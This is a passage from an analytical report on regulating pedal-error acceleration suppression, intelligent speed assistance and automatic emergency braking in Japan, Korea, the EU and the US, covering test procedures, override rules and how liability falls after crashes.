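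The ministry's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の国連基準の概要* expresses the reduction as (V₀ − V) / V₀, where V₀ is the speed without the intervention and V the speed with it. With the required 30 per cent reduction, a car with a V₀ of 10 km/h may hit the obstacle at no more than 7 km/h. Once V₀ exceeds about 11.4 km/h (8 / 0.7), the ceiling of 8 km/h is the stricter limit. At a V₀ of 15 km/h, for example, a 30 per cent reduction alone would allow 10.5 km/h.

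These limits do not require the car to disable its accelerator completely. Over a fixed distance from standstill, the square of the impact speed is proportional to the average acceleration. Reducing the speed to 70 per cent therefore means reducing both the average acceleration and the impact energy to 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). A modest car can pass by losing about half its acceleration over that first metre, while a powerful electric car has to lose more to stay under the ceiling.

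The amended version, the 01 series, entered into force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It extends the rule to light goods vehicles and adds tests at creeping speed, the slow roll of an automatic car when the driver releases the brake. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R175* (2025) records that OICA opposed the extension to goods vehicles. The ministry's press release on Japan's adoption of the changes, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026), also lists pedestrians as a new type of obstacle.

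| | Original series in Japan | 01 series in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles without a clutch pedal | Cars with fewer than ten seats | The same cars, plus goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |
| Obstacles | Vehicle, wall | Vehicle, wall, pedestrian |
| Starting condition | Stationary | Stationary or creeping |
| New models must comply from | September 2028 (imports: September 2029) | September 2030 |
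| Existing models must comply from | No date listed | September 2032 |

The creeping test is more lenient about collisions. A car passes if it avoids the obstacle or suppresses its acceleration by the moment of impact, which the ministry's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175 関係）* (2025) describes as no longer accelerating. The outline gives no maximum impact speed, so a car could roll into the pedestrian target and still pass if pressing the accelerator no longer made it go faster.

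An approved system must give the driver a visual warning. If the driver can switch the system off in advance, the car must display that it is off and follow set conditions for turning it back on. The ministry's outline lists no required pedal movement or time limit for overruling a system that has just cut the power.

The details of an override matter when a driver is caught on a level crossing. Japanese motoring organisations advise a driver caught between the barriers to keep driving forward, because the barrier arm will give way. The car would then have an obstacle directly ahead and a driver pressing hard on the accelerator. If it treats this as a pedal error, the driver needs to cancel the intervention before the train arrives. The most natural way to do that is to hold the pedal down, but a driver who has confused the pedals will do the same.

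The tests in the outline also check only that the car responds to an obstacle, not that it lets a driver accelerate deliberately. A crude system that immediately braked the car to a halt after every hard press of the accelerator at low speed, with or without an obstacle, could pass every test because the car would never reach the target, but it would be dangerous at a junction. France raised the issue of false positives at the start of the process. Nearly four years later, in July 2026, Canada told a successor group that test procedures for false positives still had to be defined, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026).

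### How often real crashes resemble the test

Transport Canada compared the regulation's criteria with recorded data from 14 crashes in which drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ACPE* (2026), the regulation would not have required ACPE to intervene in any of them. The sample is small and may not be typical, but if one in five pedal-error crashes met the criteria, a random sample of 14 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including none that did.

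The regulation sets a minimum, so a particular car might have intervened in some of those crashes anyway. Transport Canada tested three production cars from model year 2025, a Tesla Model 3, a Subaru Forester and a Toyota Crown Signia, using the UN procedures and recreations of six real crashes. It proposed further research on obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, different ways of pressing the pedal and the radar signatures of walls. The mismatch could plausibly lie in any of these areas. A driver who starts three metres from a wall, for example, has more room to gain speed and so may hit it harder, but is outside the distances used in the regulation's tests.

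The test distances partly reflect the limits of early systems. The officials who designed Japan's consumer test limited it to crashes from standstill into nearby objects other than people, partly because of what products on the market could do and partly to encourage their wider use. The UN regulation then built on Japanese technology and evaluation methods. This was a sensible way to get a first standard adopted, but the most dangerous pedal errors, such as the one at Ikebukuro, can involve higher speeds and longer distances.

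Extending the test to moving cars creates a further problem because emergency braking may act at the same time. The ministry has acknowledged that when a driver presses the wrong pedal while moving towards a target, it is hard to tell whether the pedal-error system or emergency braking intervened. Although a test can simply record that the car slowed down, a court may need to know which system failed, especially if different suppliers made them.

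By May 2026, no vehicle had gained approval under Regulation 175, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). Yet most vehicles made in Japan in recent years have a pedal-error device, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Indonesian news site VOI. Carmakers can sell those cars without the approval until a national mandate applies to them, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence of how well the systems work.

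The UN group that met in May is writing a *global technical regulation* under a separate 1998 agreement. That agreement suits countries such as the United States and Canada, where makers certify their own cars, because it harmonises requirements without requiring countries to recognise each other's approvals. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* (2026) shows that the group has received papers from Korea and from China, which is preparing a national standard. The European suppliers' association and OICA have proposed a driving simulator experiment.

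Japan planned to test a Suzuki Swift and a Daihatsu Move in October and November 2026, varying the distance and the speed of the pedal press to find where each system stops responding. Canada planned 2026 tests of a Honda Passport, a Subaru Solterra and a Toyota Prius, including attempts to provoke false positives, with preliminary results due in November. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises both plans. The Canadian tests could help fill the larger gap in the evidence, which is how often careful drivers trigger these systems. A regulator needs to know this before it can set a limit.

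### Which countries will require it

Japan was the first of the two countries to set dates. After September 2028, a new car model without a clutch pedal needs ACPE, and the stricter requirements follow in the stages listed above. Japan's periodic inspections already include reading fault codes from a car's computers. The ministry's *OBD検査対象装置の拡充について* (2025) says that these checks will cover ACPE from September 2031, for models introduced since September 2028. Fault codes can reveal a failed sensor, but they will not show that a working system misjudged the driver.

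Korea's transport ministry proposed in October 2025 that new vehicles be required to have pedal-error prevention devices, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*. The requirement would apply to passenger cars from January 2029 and to vans, trucks and special vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes from January 2030. The ministry took Japan's timetable into account when choosing these dates.

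Neither timetable does much for cars already on the road. Financial News' *Safety Certification for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices to Begin in September* (2026) reports that Korea planned to begin certifying retrofit devices in September 2026 and to subsidise them from 2027. Older drivers can have a retrofit device fitted to their current car, but this adds another company to any dispute about why the car did or did not accelerate.

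### Who pays in Japan

A person injured by a car in Japan usually does not need to prove that anyone was careless. Article 3 of the Automobile Liability Security Act, passed in 1955, makes the *operator* liable when the operation of a car kills or injures another person. The operator is whoever puts the car to use for their own benefit, which normally includes the owner and may include an employer. Germany has a similar rule for a vehicle's keeper.

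The operator can avoid liability only by proving that the operator and driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. Proving all three is difficult. Compulsory insurance pays up to ¥30 million for a death, and most owners buy more insurance for larger claims and for property damage, which Article 3 does not cover.

If a driver in a car park presses the accelerator by mistake, ACPE fails to act, and the car injures a pedestrian, the driver's mistake rules out the first of the three proofs. The operator's insurer then pays, whether or not the device should have worked. In the Ikebukuro civil case, a court similarly ordered the driver in 2023 to pay the victims' family more than ¥140 million.

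If ACPE wrongly cuts the power at a junction and a passenger is hurt, the driver may have done nothing wrong. But the operator still has to prove that the car had no defect or malfunction, and the power cut itself is evidence of one. The operator may therefore owe compensation for an intervention the driver did not want. An injured driver who is also the operator cannot claim against themselves under Article 3, because it protects only other people, and has to seek compensation from the other vehicle's operator, their own insurer or the carmaker.

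Claims against the carmaker fall mainly under the Product Liability Act of 1994. The claimant must prove that the product had a defect, that the defect caused the harm and how much loss resulted, but does not need to show negligence. The Act defines a defect as a lack of the safety that the product ordinarily should provide, considering its nature, its foreseeable use and the time of delivery. A maker may avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge available at delivery could not have revealed the defect. An insurer that has paid the victim can also seek reimbursement from a responsible maker, but must prove the same points.

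Compliance with Regulation 175 is not among the defences listed in the Act, but it would probably influence a court's view of what safety a car ordinarily provides. If the system failed to intervene when an obstacle was three metres away, for example, the maker could point out that no rule required a response at that distance. This argument would be weaker if the maker's advertising had promised more. If the system intervened wrongly, passing the tests would prove little, because they don't check for that error.

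A working ACPE mandate could also change how courts treat pedal errors. Toyota's defence was that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. In a car with ACPE, the same argument could also help a claimant show that the system should have intervened. The driver would still be at fault, but the maker would have to explain why a device built for this mistake did not respond to it.

### The Gangneung crash and the claim that the car was to blame

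In December 2022, a grandmother was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Dohyun, through the Korean city of Gangneung when their Tivoli Air SUV sped out of control and crashed, killing the boy. The family sued KG Mobility (KGM), the carmaker formerly called Ssangyong Motor, for 920 million won. They argued that an electronic fault had caused the acceleration and that automatic emergency braking (AEB) should have stopped the car.

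The event data recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed and the brake released for the last five seconds, while the speed rose only from 110 to 116 km/h. The family thought a car at full throttle would have gained more speed, and concluded that the recorder was wrong. Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause* describes how, on 19 April 2024, they had the same model driven on a road in Gangneung with a camera and a transmission diagnostic device installed. A re-enactment can show how an intact car accelerates, but it is less informative about a car that has already been in a collision, as the Tivoli had.

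The AEB did not activate, but this evidence was also ambiguous. KGM said the system was designed to yield when the driver pressed the accelerator far enough, so it worked as intended if the grandmother had her foot on the accelerator. If she was pressing the brake, the AEB's failure to act would support the claim of a wider electronic fault. The court had to decide which pedal she had pressed before it could choose between these explanations.

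In May 2025, the Gangneung branch of the Chuncheon District Court ruled for KGM, citing pedal misoperation, as Asia Business Daily's *Driver Loses Sudden Acceleration Lawsuit Over Grandson's Death* reports. The family said it would appeal. Korean product liability law lets a court presume a defect if the harm occurred during normal use, came from something within the maker's control and would not ordinarily happen without a defect. A finding of pedal error undermines that presumption because a driver's mistake is an ordinary explanation outside the maker's control. The family has campaigned for a law that would require the manufacturer to establish the cause.

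Korean criminal courts have also rejected claims of sudden acceleration. A driver whose car killed nine people near Seoul's City Hall in 2024 received five years in prison on appeal, according to *Driver of '14 Casualties' City Hall Station Wrong-Way Incident, Sentence Reduced* (Financial News, 2025). In June 2026, a court on Jeju island sentenced the driver of a rented van to four years after a crash at a ferry port killed or injured 14 people. The court blamed negligence rather than a fault in the van, according to *급발진 아닌 과실”…‘14명 사상’ 우도 돌진사고 60대 렌터카 운전자 금고 4년* (임성준, 2026).

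The outcome can also depend on compensation. A truck driver who killed four people at a market in Bucheon left prison with a suspended sentence in October 2026 after settling with all the victims' families, according to *부천 제일시장 4명 사망 참사 트럭 운전자, 2심서 집행유예로 석방* (김나리, 2026). Korea's proposed mandate would not apply to new light trucks until 2030 and would still exclude trucks above 3.5 tonnes.

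## Speed limiters: the EU's overridable system and US court-ordered devices

A speed limiter can hold a car back for a whole journey, while a pedal-error system acts for a few seconds. *Intelligent speed assistance* (ISA) identifies the local speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or reduces the engine's power. New cars in the EU must have ISA, but drivers can always override it. Several American jurisdictions order a stricter version for people who speed dangerously or repeatedly, which lets them exceed the limit only briefly, if at all.

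The EU's General Safety Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new cars, vans, trucks and buses. According to the Council of the European Union (2021), the requirement applied to new types of these vehicles from July 2022 and to all new ones from July 2024. Carmakers must let the driver switch ISA off, and the system must not prevent the driver from exceeding the speed it prompts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements.

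### How the car finds the limit

ISA can use a camera, a map or both. Software reads the signs the camera picks up, while a satellite receiver places the car on a digital map that stores speed limits. A map may not include recent roadworks, and a camera can't read a sign hidden by a lorry, so the European Commission regards the combination as the state of the art. When the two conflict, a physical sign showing a numerical limit should take precedence. The software still has to work out which road the sign applies to, which is difficult where a slip road runs beside a motorway.

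To gain approval, the car must drive past at least three different numerical speed-limit signs that are not on its map. It must show each limit within two seconds of passing the sign, or about 72 metres at 130 km/h. This checks that the car can respond to temporary limits.

The car must also complete a drive on public roads, normally of 400 km, with at least a quarter of the distance on urban streets, a quarter on other ordinary roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads. It passes if it identifies the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance and at least 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road. A car that drove 100 km in town and 100 km on motorways could therefore be wrong for 20 km of each and still pass, if it made no mistakes on the other 200 km.

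The 90 per cent requirement applies only in good conditions, so it excludes faded signs, signs hidden by leaves or snow, and driving in fog or heavy rain. It is also measured by distance, regardless of the size or direction of each error. A car that reads a 120 km/h limit as 50 for one kilometre scores the same as a car that reads it as 130, although only the first error could slow the car down.

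Maps also go out of date. The carmaker must keep the system at the required accuracy for 14 years after building the car, but must provide free map updates for only the first seven and may charge a reasonable fee after that. If an owner declines to pay and the car later slows for a limit that no longer exists, a court may have to decide whether the carmaker or the owner is responsible for the old map.

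### Warning the driver or cutting the power

A carmaker can meet the ISA requirement without ever overruling the driver, because it can choose a warning instead of a *speed control function*, which reduces the engine's power. The three permitted warnings are a flashing symbol followed by a sound, a flashing symbol followed by vibration or resistance in the accelerator pedal, and pedal resistance alone. A driver just over the limit hears the sound after six seconds, and one travelling at 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears it after three. The sound must stop within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver.

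A speed control function must start to act within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit the system has identified. It reduces torque until the car settles at that limit or up to 5 km/h below it. In cars and vans it may also apply the brakes. The car must not slow at more than 3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but much gentler than an emergency stop.

The driver can override ISA by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. The maker is not allowed to require the driver to press the pedal all the way to the floor, unless the driver has chosen that stricter setting. A hard press shows what the driver wants much more clearly here than in a pedal error, because a driver who presses harder while ISA holds the car at 50 km/h almost certainly wants to go faster.

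After an override, the limiter stays off until the car drops back to the limit, the driver releases the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the system identifies a lower limit. For example, if the system wrongly identifies a limit of 80 km/h on a 120 km/h road and the driver overrides it, the limiter will restart if the system then wrongly identifies a limit of 60 km/h.

The driver can also switch ISA off, fully or partly, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. ISA is easy to reconcile with the Vienna Convention, which accepts systems that the driver can override or switch off, but these powers also limit how much ISA can achieve. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argues in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* that systems that cut engine power are the most effective and the best liked, but the law allows carmakers to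 fit a system that beeps instead.

### Evidence from the road

The European Commission wanted to assess the different kinds of feedback by the end of 2025. It required carmakers to report what share of the time or distance people drive with ISA on, and how often they observe or override the limits it identifies. Approval authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024.

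Those figures can show whether drivers tolerate a cut in engine power better than a beep, but they are a poor guide to how often the system identifies the wrong limit. The reports compare the driver's speed with the limit the system identified, which may differ from the real one. A high rate of overrides could mean that many drivers want to speed, or that many of the system's limits are wrong. Finding out which would require comparing the system's limits with the actual signs on a sample of ordinary journeys, including some in bad weather.

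Early reports from Virginia, whose limiters are much harder to override, confirm that wrong limits occur. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that about 100 drivers there had received a device by November 2026. Some reported that it had placed their car on the wrong road. These complaints don't establish an error rate, because they don't include how far the cars drove without trouble.

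The evidence on speeding is also hard to apply to repeat offenders. New York City has tried ISA in its municipal vehicles, and the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* calls the pilot a success. But the city can discipline its employees, so they may respond to a limiter in a work vehicle differently from people with a long record of speeding in their own cars.

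### When the EU system has the wrong limit

If a car displays a limit of 70 km/h on a road where the limit is 50, a driver who follows the display is speeding. The European Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and says the driver is always responsible for obeying the traffic rules. The car's manual must also explain this.

The Commission's reason is that signs may be missing, vandalised or badly placed, and no system can read all of them. The driver can also look at the road, and is free to go slower than the display suggests. If drivers could blame the display, speed limits would be hard to enforce, because the police would struggle to check what it had shown. For privacy reasons, ISA may not keep data about individual speeding incidents unless it needs the data to operate or other vehicle rules require it.

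An error in the other direction can cause a crash even when nobody is speeding. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when its camera reads a 50 km/h sign on an exit road. The speed control function slows the car at the maximum permitted rate, which reduces its speed by about 22 km/h in two seconds. If neither driver did anything, a vehicle following one second behind, or about 33 metres, would hit the car 4.7 seconds after it started to slow.

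The driver in front can lawfully press the accelerator harder and return to 120, because the real limit has not changed. Most drivers would probably do so quickly, since it is a natural response to losing speed unexpectedly. But a driver who hesitates for two or three seconds is not obviously careless, and the Commission's statement about obeying traffic rules does not settle who pays for the collision. The following driver may be liable for following too closely. The injured person may also have a claim against the carmaker, partly under the EU Product Liability Directive.

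Passing the 400 km drive would be a weak answer to that claim, because the test allows some wrong limits but does not establish that a sudden drop of 70 km/h on a motorway is safe. The claimant could suggest that the car should have ignored such a drop unless the map confirmed it, or slowed more gently. The carmaker also could not argue that EU law forced it to cut the power, because it could have chosen a warning instead.

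The claimant may find it hard to prove which limit the system had identified. The General Safety Regulation requires an event data recorder that stores the state of the car's safety systems around a collision. But it allows national authorities to receive that data only for accident research and analysis, which could make it difficult to use in a private claim.

### American devices for dangerous speeders

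No federal rule requires ISA in American cars. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required new cars to warn drivers who went more than 10 mph over the limit. Newsom objected that vehicle safety standards were a federal responsibility. In July 2025, the federal government withdrew a 2016 proposal to put speed limiters on new heavy trucks and buses. Those limiters would have enforced one top speed everywhere, so they would not have needed a camera or a map.

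States have instead aimed speed limiters at drivers with bad records. A contractor connects a device to the car's computer. The device uses satellite positioning to find the speed limit and then restricts the accelerator, but it cannot brake or stop the engine. Washington DC began its programme on 1 October 2025, according to the city's motor vehicle department (DC DMV, 2025). On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first state to follow, according to Boleman's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026). Washington State's law takes effect in January 2029, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1596* (2025).

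In Washington, D.C., a driver convicted of aggravated reckless driving must enrol in the city's intelligent speed assistance (ISA) programme. The offence means reckless driving at 30 mph or more over the limit, or at 20 mph or more over if the driver also injures someone, hits another vehicle or causes at least $1,000 of damage. The driver cannot wait out a licence suspension instead, according to DC DMV's *ISA Program Frequently Asked Questions*.

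Virginia gives judges more choice. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 2096* (2025), a court may order a limiter instead of a suspension for some kinds of reckless driving. The court must impose one or the other on a reckless speeder who exceeded 100 mph. Street racers can receive up to two years with a limiter, or five years after a fourth conviction. Drivers who get too many penalty points may choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with a limiter.

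Washington State requires drivers to use the device for the first 120 days after a licence suspension for repeated moving violations, if at least one violation involved "excessive speeding". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025) defines this as at least 10 mph over a limit of 40 mph or less, or at least 20 mph over a higher limit. Courts must also order the device for at least six months when they sentence someone whose traffic crime involved excessive speeding.

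| | Washington DC | Virginia | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Applicable limit | Applicable limit | Posted limit |
| Override | Short, up to a certain speed over the limit | None in the statute; the device allows 5 mph over for 30 seconds, twice each time the driver starts the car | Three times a month |
| Tampering or other violations | 60 to 120 extra days for each programme violation | Tampering is a misdemeanour, with a fine, jail or both | Tampering is a gross misdemeanour, also for anyone who knowingly helps |
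| Liability of maker or installer | Programme statute is silent | Device maker must carry insurance | Immunity for vehicle makers and dealers only |

Illinois will start its programme in January 2028, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Illinois Intelligent Speed Assistance Law* (2026). The programme is for people who lose their licences after repeated convictions for driving at least 26 mph over the limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4948* treats tampering as a violation of the programme. Hurd adds that New Mexico, Georgia and Maryland are preparing similar schemes, and that ten other states introduced bills in 2026.

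New York State passed a law in May 2026 that allows New York City to require a speed limiter after 16 camera violations in 12 months. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's Stop Super Speeders Proposal* (2026) describes these as violations recorded by speed cameras in school zones, whereas WABC's *'Super speeder' drivers in New York will have to install speed-limiting devices* (2026) includes red-light cameras. The device must stay in the car for at least a year, and longer after repeat offences, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*. Roads & Bridges' *New York Targets ‘Super Speeders’ with Built-In Speed Limiters* reports that an owner who does not install it within 45 days may lose the car's registration. Cameras usually identify a number plate, not a driver, so the limiter may also restrict relatives who share the car and have never had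 a ticket.

### Who answers for a faulty court-ordered device

Hurd gives the example of a device that places a car on a 35 mph street when it is on a 65 mph highway. The car would then slow down in fast traffic. If the override adds 5 mph to the limit the device has identified, the driver can reach only 40 mph, and only for 30 seconds. Such an override may help with a short merge, but it does little when the device has the wrong limit.

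Virginia's statute addresses some of these problems. A device must not impede the safe operation of the car, and its maker must carry insurance for defects in the device and mistakes in installation and maintenance. An injured person must still prove that the maker is liable, but the insurance should allow a person who wins to collect damages. The device must also keep an electronic log for the programme's administrators. If the log includes the car's position and the limit the device applied, it could provide the evidence that a European claimant may lack.

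Under Washington State's act, a vehicle's maker, distributor or retailer is not liable for harm that a court-ordered speed limiter causes, unless it knowingly repairs or updates the device and that work causes the harm. This is fair to a company whose car someone else has modified. The immunity doesn't cover the company that makes or installs the limiter. It also doesn't cover speed limiters that carmakers build into new cars, because the act excludes them from its definition of the device.

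The same act makes the driver "exclusively responsible" for operating the car safely and lawfully. Those words seem to mean that drivers cannot excuse traffic violations by blaming the limiter, a rule the act also states directly. They would probably be a weak defense for a device maker facing a claim, because the Washington State Legislature would not have needed to give carmakers a separate immunity if the driver's responsibility already excluded everyone else's liability.

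### Should the driver be able to override the limiter?

The main argument for an override is that the system can be wrong about the road. A driver can often see that a 50 km/h sign applies to an exit, and can correct the error faster than a mapmaker can. An override also fits better with holding the driver responsible. In Washington State, drivers with court-ordered devices bear exclusive responsibility even though the device controls part of the car's response. They can still brake or pull over, but neither helps much if the car is in danger because it is going too slowly.

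Supporters also cite emergencies, such as merging or finishing an overtaking manoeuvre, but this argument is easy to exaggerate because the car still accelerates normally below the limit and braking is often safer. Virginia's extra 5 mph lets a car gain only about 67 metres in 30 seconds on traffic moving at the limit, which is enough to finish passing one car but not to escape from someone driving much faster.

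The argument against an override is that the people most likely to use it are those who want to speed. According to the New York State Senate page, a person hit at 35 mph is five times more likely to die than one hit at 20 mph. Taking away a dangerous driver's licence often fails to keep that person off the road. More than 70 per cent of people with suspended licences continue to drive, according to a figure cited by the Washington State Legislature. A driver with a limiter is probably safer for everyone else than an unlicensed driver in an unrestricted car, even if the device sometimes makes mistakes.

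It therefore makes sense to give ordinary drivers a full right to override the limiter and to restrict that right for people with a proven record of dangerous driving. A court can justify a restriction on one dangerous driver that would be hard to justify for every buyer of a new car. But the device is just as likely to apply the wrong speed limit in an offender's car, and that endangers passengers and the drivers behind as well as the offender.

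Washington State limits how many times a driver can use the override, but its act sets no fixed ceiling of 5 mph, so an override may help more when the device has the wrong speed limit. However, a commuter who crosses the same badly mapped stretch twice a day would use up a month's allowance on the second morning. A better design might let drivers report a suspected error and regain normal power until they leave that road, while the device records the location for someone to check. Drivers could abuse this, but the record would make repeated false reports easy to find.

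## The US standard for automatic emergency braking

A federal rule will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) in new American cars, but none requires pedal-error systems or speed limiters. Congress ordered the AEB rule in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as FMVSS 127. It applies to cars, vans and pickups with a maximum loaded weight of up to 4,536 kg. Vehicles built from 1 September 2029 must comply, although NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move that date to 2031.

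NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. Most new cars already have some form of AEB because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to install it. They have now met the last part of that pledge, which covered heavier pickups and vans, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the pledge covered only low-speed braking, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h.

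### Warning, power and brakes

When a crash is imminent, the car must warn the driver with a rapid beep and a red symbol close to the line of sight, and turn down the radio so the driver hears the beep. It must also apply the brakes, or add force if the driver is braking too gently. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* does not specify how long before the braking the warning must come. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 0.9 g, which is close to the limit on dry asphalt, needs about 28 metres to stop, so it must start braking about 1.3 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. A driver who needs two or three seconds to respond to the warning will brake too late unless the carmaker has chosen to give the warning much earlier.

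The standard does not mention cutting the engine's power. It defines AEB as a system that controls the brakes, whereas its definition of adaptive cruise control includes the engine as well. A carmaker still has good reason to cut the power first, because an engine that keeps driving the car forward lengthens the stop, as NHTSA found in its tests of brake-throttle override.

The AEB tests avoid this problem because the tester fully releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning. If cruise control is on, nobody is pressing the pedal, and the car's software has to cancel its own command for power. The standard therefore requires the car to brake when the driver fails to, but no test checks what the car does when the driver is still accelerating.

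### What the car must avoid

| Target | Test speed, driver does not brake (km/h) | Test speed, driver brakes too gently (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 | 70–100 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 | 70–100 | Day |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 | – | Day and dark |
| Adult jogging across from the left | 10–60 | – | Day |
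| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 | – | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | – | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | – | Day and dark |

A car fails if it touches the target even once in any of these tests, which NHTSA can run at any speed in each range. In the tests with gentle braking, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h would need 98 metres to stop, so the AEB has to supply the rest of the braking.

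The dark tests take place in no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, once with low beams and once with high beams. They matter because 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The test with the child behind the parked cars, probably the hardest target to detect in time, takes place only in daylight.

AEB must also work at speeds above those in the tests, up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. At those speeds the car must brake when a collision is "imminent" but does not have to avoid it. The standard does not define "imminent". When carmakers asked for a definition, NHTSA (2024) replied that they may decide when to warn and brake, provided that their decision is not "clearly erroneous". Makers therefore choose the threshold at which the car overrides its driver, and a plaintiff would most want to dispute that choice.

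Two further tests check for unwanted braking. UN Regulation 175, which covers pedal-error systems, has no such tests. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roads, which can look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver, so a car could wrongly brake at 0.24 g for two seconds, losing about 17 km/h, and still pass.

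Both tests take place in daylight on a straight, dry road with no bridges, gantries or overhead signs. Such structures can also reflect radar, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for an overpass. NHTSA considered requiring data storage instead of these tests, but the standard has no such requirement. FMVSS 127 therefore does not guarantee drivers a record of what the sensors detected when a car brakes needlessly.

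The car must also monitor its own AEB and show a warning light if the system malfunctions or if something like dirt on a sensor reduces its performance. NHTSA confirmed Toyota's reading that the car may then weaken the AEB or turn it off, as long as the light is on. This is sensible when a misaligned sensor might trigger false braking. But if someone is hurt because the AEB did not brake, the car may have lawfully switched it off, and the dispute may then be about whether the driver should have noticed the light.

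### Switching AEB off, or pressing the accelerator

Carmakers may not install an AEB off switch, except in police vehicles. AEB is allowed to turn off as a side effect when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive, a towing mode or another system that interferes with it, but it must normally come back on the next time the car starts.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main US trade group, and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow a switch for turning AEB off. They listed situations in which AEB could be a nuisance or a danger, including parades, racetracks, off-road driving and carrying a kayak that hangs over the windscreen. Volkswagen also had data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where the UN rule on emergency braking for cars, Regulation 152, allows drivers to turn the system off. Over more than 12 million trips, drivers had done so on fewer than 0.005 per cent,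 or about 600.

NHTSA was unpersuaded. It replied that a well-designed system would recognise the kayak, and that European roads and driving habits differ from American ones. The second point is true, but the difference would have to be very large for 600 trips in 12 million to become a serious loss of protection. The same figures suggest that few drivers would mind not having the switch.

FMVSS 127 has no clause about a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator. A system that yields to a hard press seems to be allowed, because it can still pass every test with the pedal released. A system that ignores the accelerator and keeps braking can also pass. Someone injured when a system yielded could argue that AEB must "operate" whenever a collision is imminent, with no exception for the accelerator, but little in the standard supports this argument apart from that word.

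Unlike the US standard, UN Regulation 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for example by flooring the accelerator. This is a weakness when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake, but it helps when the car brakes for a shadow on the motorway. An American buyer could in principle get a car with no off switch and no way to override false braking.

The difference also affects liability. If a car approved under Regulation 152 stops braking because the driver floored the accelerator, its maker can point out that the regulation required some means of interruption. An American maker whose car does the same thing chose that design, so a plaintiff can propose an alternative, such as a system that keeps braking when the driver suddenly presses the accelerator and a pedestrian is two metres ahead. Federal preemption may limit some of these claims.

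### Can a car pass every time?

The carmakers' first objection was that nobody could reliably meet the no-contact requirement. In NHTSA's 2023 research, the best car hit a target only in three of five tests with a braking car ahead, at about 5 km/h or less. According to the Alliance, every car that NHTSA tested at 65 km/h in the dark hit the pedestrian target at least once.

NHTSA found the same results encouraging, because nobody had designed these cars to meet the standard and one that could meet it cost less than the average new car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had also found that the share of cars that always avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h rose from 10 per cent in model year 2023 to 56 per cent in model year 2024. The law also lets NHTSA issue standards that force makers to develop better technology, so the agency did not need to find a car that already passed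 every test.

The carmakers also wanted each test to allow more than one attempt, for example by requiring a car to pass five runs out of seven. A car that avoids the target in 95 per cent of runs, with each run independent of the others, has a 60 per cent chance of passing ten single-run tests in a row. The chance rises to 96 per cent if each test requires only five successes in seven runs.

NHTSA refused to allow repeated attempts. It explained that its older braking standard allows them because human test drivers vary in how well they brake, whereas FMVSS 127 uses automatic braking and a robot. But sensors vary as well. The Alliance cited NHTSA's own tests of three cars, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in that time. To pass on its worst run, a car has to brake earlier than necessary on most of the others, which leaves less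 time to check whether the danger is real.

### Would the rule cause more unwanted braking?

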